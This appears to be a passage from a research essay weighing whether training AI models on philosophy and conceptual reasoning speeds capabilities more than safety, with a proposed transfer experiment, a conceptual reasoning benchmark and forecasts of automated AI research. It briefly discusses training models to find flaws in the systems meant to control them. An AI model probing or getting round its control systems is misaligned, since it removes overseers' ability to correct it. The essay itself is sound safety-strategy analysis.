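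The commenter also thought that a small group could add little to general abilities because companies already work so hard on them. The commenter worried more about neglected abilities that would help an AI take over, because a small group could make a difference there. One example would be training a model to find flaws in the systems meant to control it.

The argument about methods is convincing for mathematics, but less so for AI research as a whole. A computer can check whether a program runs faster, but finding out whether a research direction is promising takes months of work and a lot of computing power. The critic thought inventing new architectures depends mainly on judging which directions are promising. Another commenter disagreed and attributed most progress to narrower skills, such as running large training systems.

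Even if that commenter is right today, judgement will matter more as AI takes over everything else. Suppose judgement takes up a fifth of the time in AI research and AI makes the other four fifths instantaneous. Research then goes five times as fast, and doubling the speed of judgement makes it ten times as fast. Companies would notice this too and start to train judgement themselves. Because they would soon match a safety group's work, that work would do less harm, but it would also give safety research less of a head start.

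### Can the work be both easy and harmless?

The critic accused supporters of holding three inconsistent beliefs: that improving these abilities is tractable, that they overlap with general ability, and that companies have already found all the easy general improvements. If an easy gain in philosophy also improves general ability, then companies have missed an easy general improvement.

The commenter argued that the beliefs can be compatible, using the example of Ainu, a language of northern Japan with very few speakers left. A speaker could make a model much better at debating ethics in Ainu. That task overlaps heavily with debating ethics in English, but the model's English debates wouldn't improve, because it could already debate and lacked only Ainu.

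The commenter had seen something similar in decision theory. Claude Sonnet 3.5 or 3.7 would sometimes justify a choice by writing that 0 was greater than 1, a mistake the commenter didn't remember these models making in other mathematics. A few examples might teach such a model to apply the arithmetic it already knows to philosophy, without making it any better at arithmetic.

The charge of inconsistency therefore fails, because philosophy can draw on general skills even if training in philosophy doesn't improve them. But this defence only covers work that applies existing skills to a neglected subject. A new technique that improved reasoning wherever answers can't be checked would be the kind of general improvement the critic had in mind. The commenter mostly avoids such techniques and prefers jobs like recording philosophers' discussions or writing instructions for a model that grades arguments.

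Greenblatt and Stastny's plan is more open to this criticism because it is broader. They want models that make good decisions under deep uncertainty, and a company would want such models too when choosing its next research project.

The critic feared that better strategists would mostly help companies lobby against a pause, since companies have the best models and the most computing power. The commenter suggested narrowing Dai's plan by training models to judge whether a pause is needed, rather than to find ways to win support for one. Unlike lobbying skill, which helps whoever has more of it, skill at judging that question should help whichever side is right.

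### An experiment nobody has published

Without a measurement, people can easily make arguments like these support the conclusion they want. A commenter on Soares's *A note about differential technological development* pointed out that most of the supposed benefits to alignment haven't happened yet, so people can reach almost any conclusion and will tend to decide that their own work is good.

Researchers could train one copy of a model on conceptual reasoning and another on mathematics, with the same computing power, and leave a third copy unchanged. They would then test all three on new conceptual questions, on AI research tasks, and on finding flaws in control systems. To compare the gains, they could convert each into months of ordinary progress by checking how long successive models from the leading companies took to improve by the same amount.

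Dividing the gain in AI research by the gain in conceptual reasoning would give a rough estimate of *d*/*s*. If the training advanced conceptual reasoning by six months and AI research by two weeks, the ratio would be about 0.08. The project would then be worthwhile even if AI sped up safety work by only 10%. If the training instead advanced AI research by four months, AI would have to more than triple the pace of safety work for the project to be worthwhile.

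The result could change with model size, so researchers would have to repeat the experiment at different sizes. The experiment would also cover only the training data, not the method. To find out whether the method spreads, they could ask a separate team to use it for AI research. The critic wants people who do such work to invite outside criticism and to decide beforehand what they will do with a dangerous result.

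No experiment like this appears to be public. The critic mentions training on logic problems that improved scores on unrelated mathematics tests, and Mehta and colleagues found that training on some programming tasks helped with others. Both are examples of transfer, but neither involved training on philosophy. The commenter, however, reports that capability researchers usually think a philosophy dataset wouldn't help much because it is too distant from what customers use models for. That is only hearsay, though those researchers would welcome a dataset that helped.

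Researchers do now have a way to measure the conceptual side. Cooper and colleagues' index, which Redwood Research built with Anthropic, combines three tests:

- Judging arguments (60% of the score). Experts rated 1,461 arguments against 560 written positions, and a model scores well if its ratings match theirs.
- Consistency (20%). A model shouldn't, for instance, think that A and B are both true with a higher probability than it gives to A alone.
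- Decision theory (20%). The 407 questions include situations in which an agent has to deal with copies of itself.

Because the experts don't always agree with one another, Cooper and colleagues expect even an ideal model to score only about 85 on the arguments. That puts the highest realistic total at

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score on the conceptual reasoning index, 73.6. Claude Fable 5, Muse Spark 1.2 and Gemini 3.6 Flash were their companies' strongest models on many other benchmarks, but each scored lower on the index than another model from the same company. Conceptual reasoning can therefore vary somewhat independently of other abilities. However, scores on the index have risen steadily since late 2024, while models were improving at nearly everything else. These comparisons involve finished models that differ in many ways,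 so they can't show how training one ability affects another.

The index may also influence what companies train. Competition for high scores was a drawback of ARC Evals' tests, but here it could be useful, because it would give companies a reason to work on an ability they neglect. Epoch AI notes that the arguments aren't public and researchers must ask Redwood for access. This makes it harder to raise a score just by training on the answers.

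### Which kind of research will AI speed up first?

AI may speed up either safety or capabilities research before the other, whatever safety researchers do. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* collects several forecasts. In a study by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, experts gave a 20% chance that AI would make AI research three times as fast by 2029, and forecasters with strong track records gave 8%. Forethought, a research group, estimated a roughly 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one. The AI Futures Project predicted that the development of better algorithms would be sped up tenfold in December 2031.

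None of these forecasts separates safety research from capability research, so we can't infer the order from them. The first also seems conservative compared with the doubling in pace that METR reported at Anthropic, though the two didn't measure quite the same thing.

Capability research has the advantage of clearer goals, such as cheaper training or a higher score. But a commenter on the same post argued that task length could favour alignment, because much alignment research breaks down into jobs of minutes or hours, while capability research on future systems may need tasks that last for months. Public models can now do some tasks that take a skilled person a full day, so alignment researchers should already be seeing this advantage. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, in which agents read most of the transcripts, is a good example.

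But deciding on a strategy or finding a missing concept is very different from reading transcripts. It can take years, and the answer may never be checkable. AI could speed up experiments and audits early but conceptual work last. This is the best reason to try to improve conceptual reasoning deliberately, and it applies only if the leakage turns out to be small.

Safety researchers can also make better use of the abilities models already have. One reader of the critic's essay thought that computing power and access to models mattered most for handing safety research over to AI, and carried less risk than improving the models. Mathematics is an obvious place to start because AI is already very good at it. In a May 2026 post, a LessWrong user complained that almost nobody was building the tools to turn more than $100 million of computing credits into mathematics useful for safety. Such tools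 wouldn't make any model more capable, but much of the money would go to the companies building the next models.
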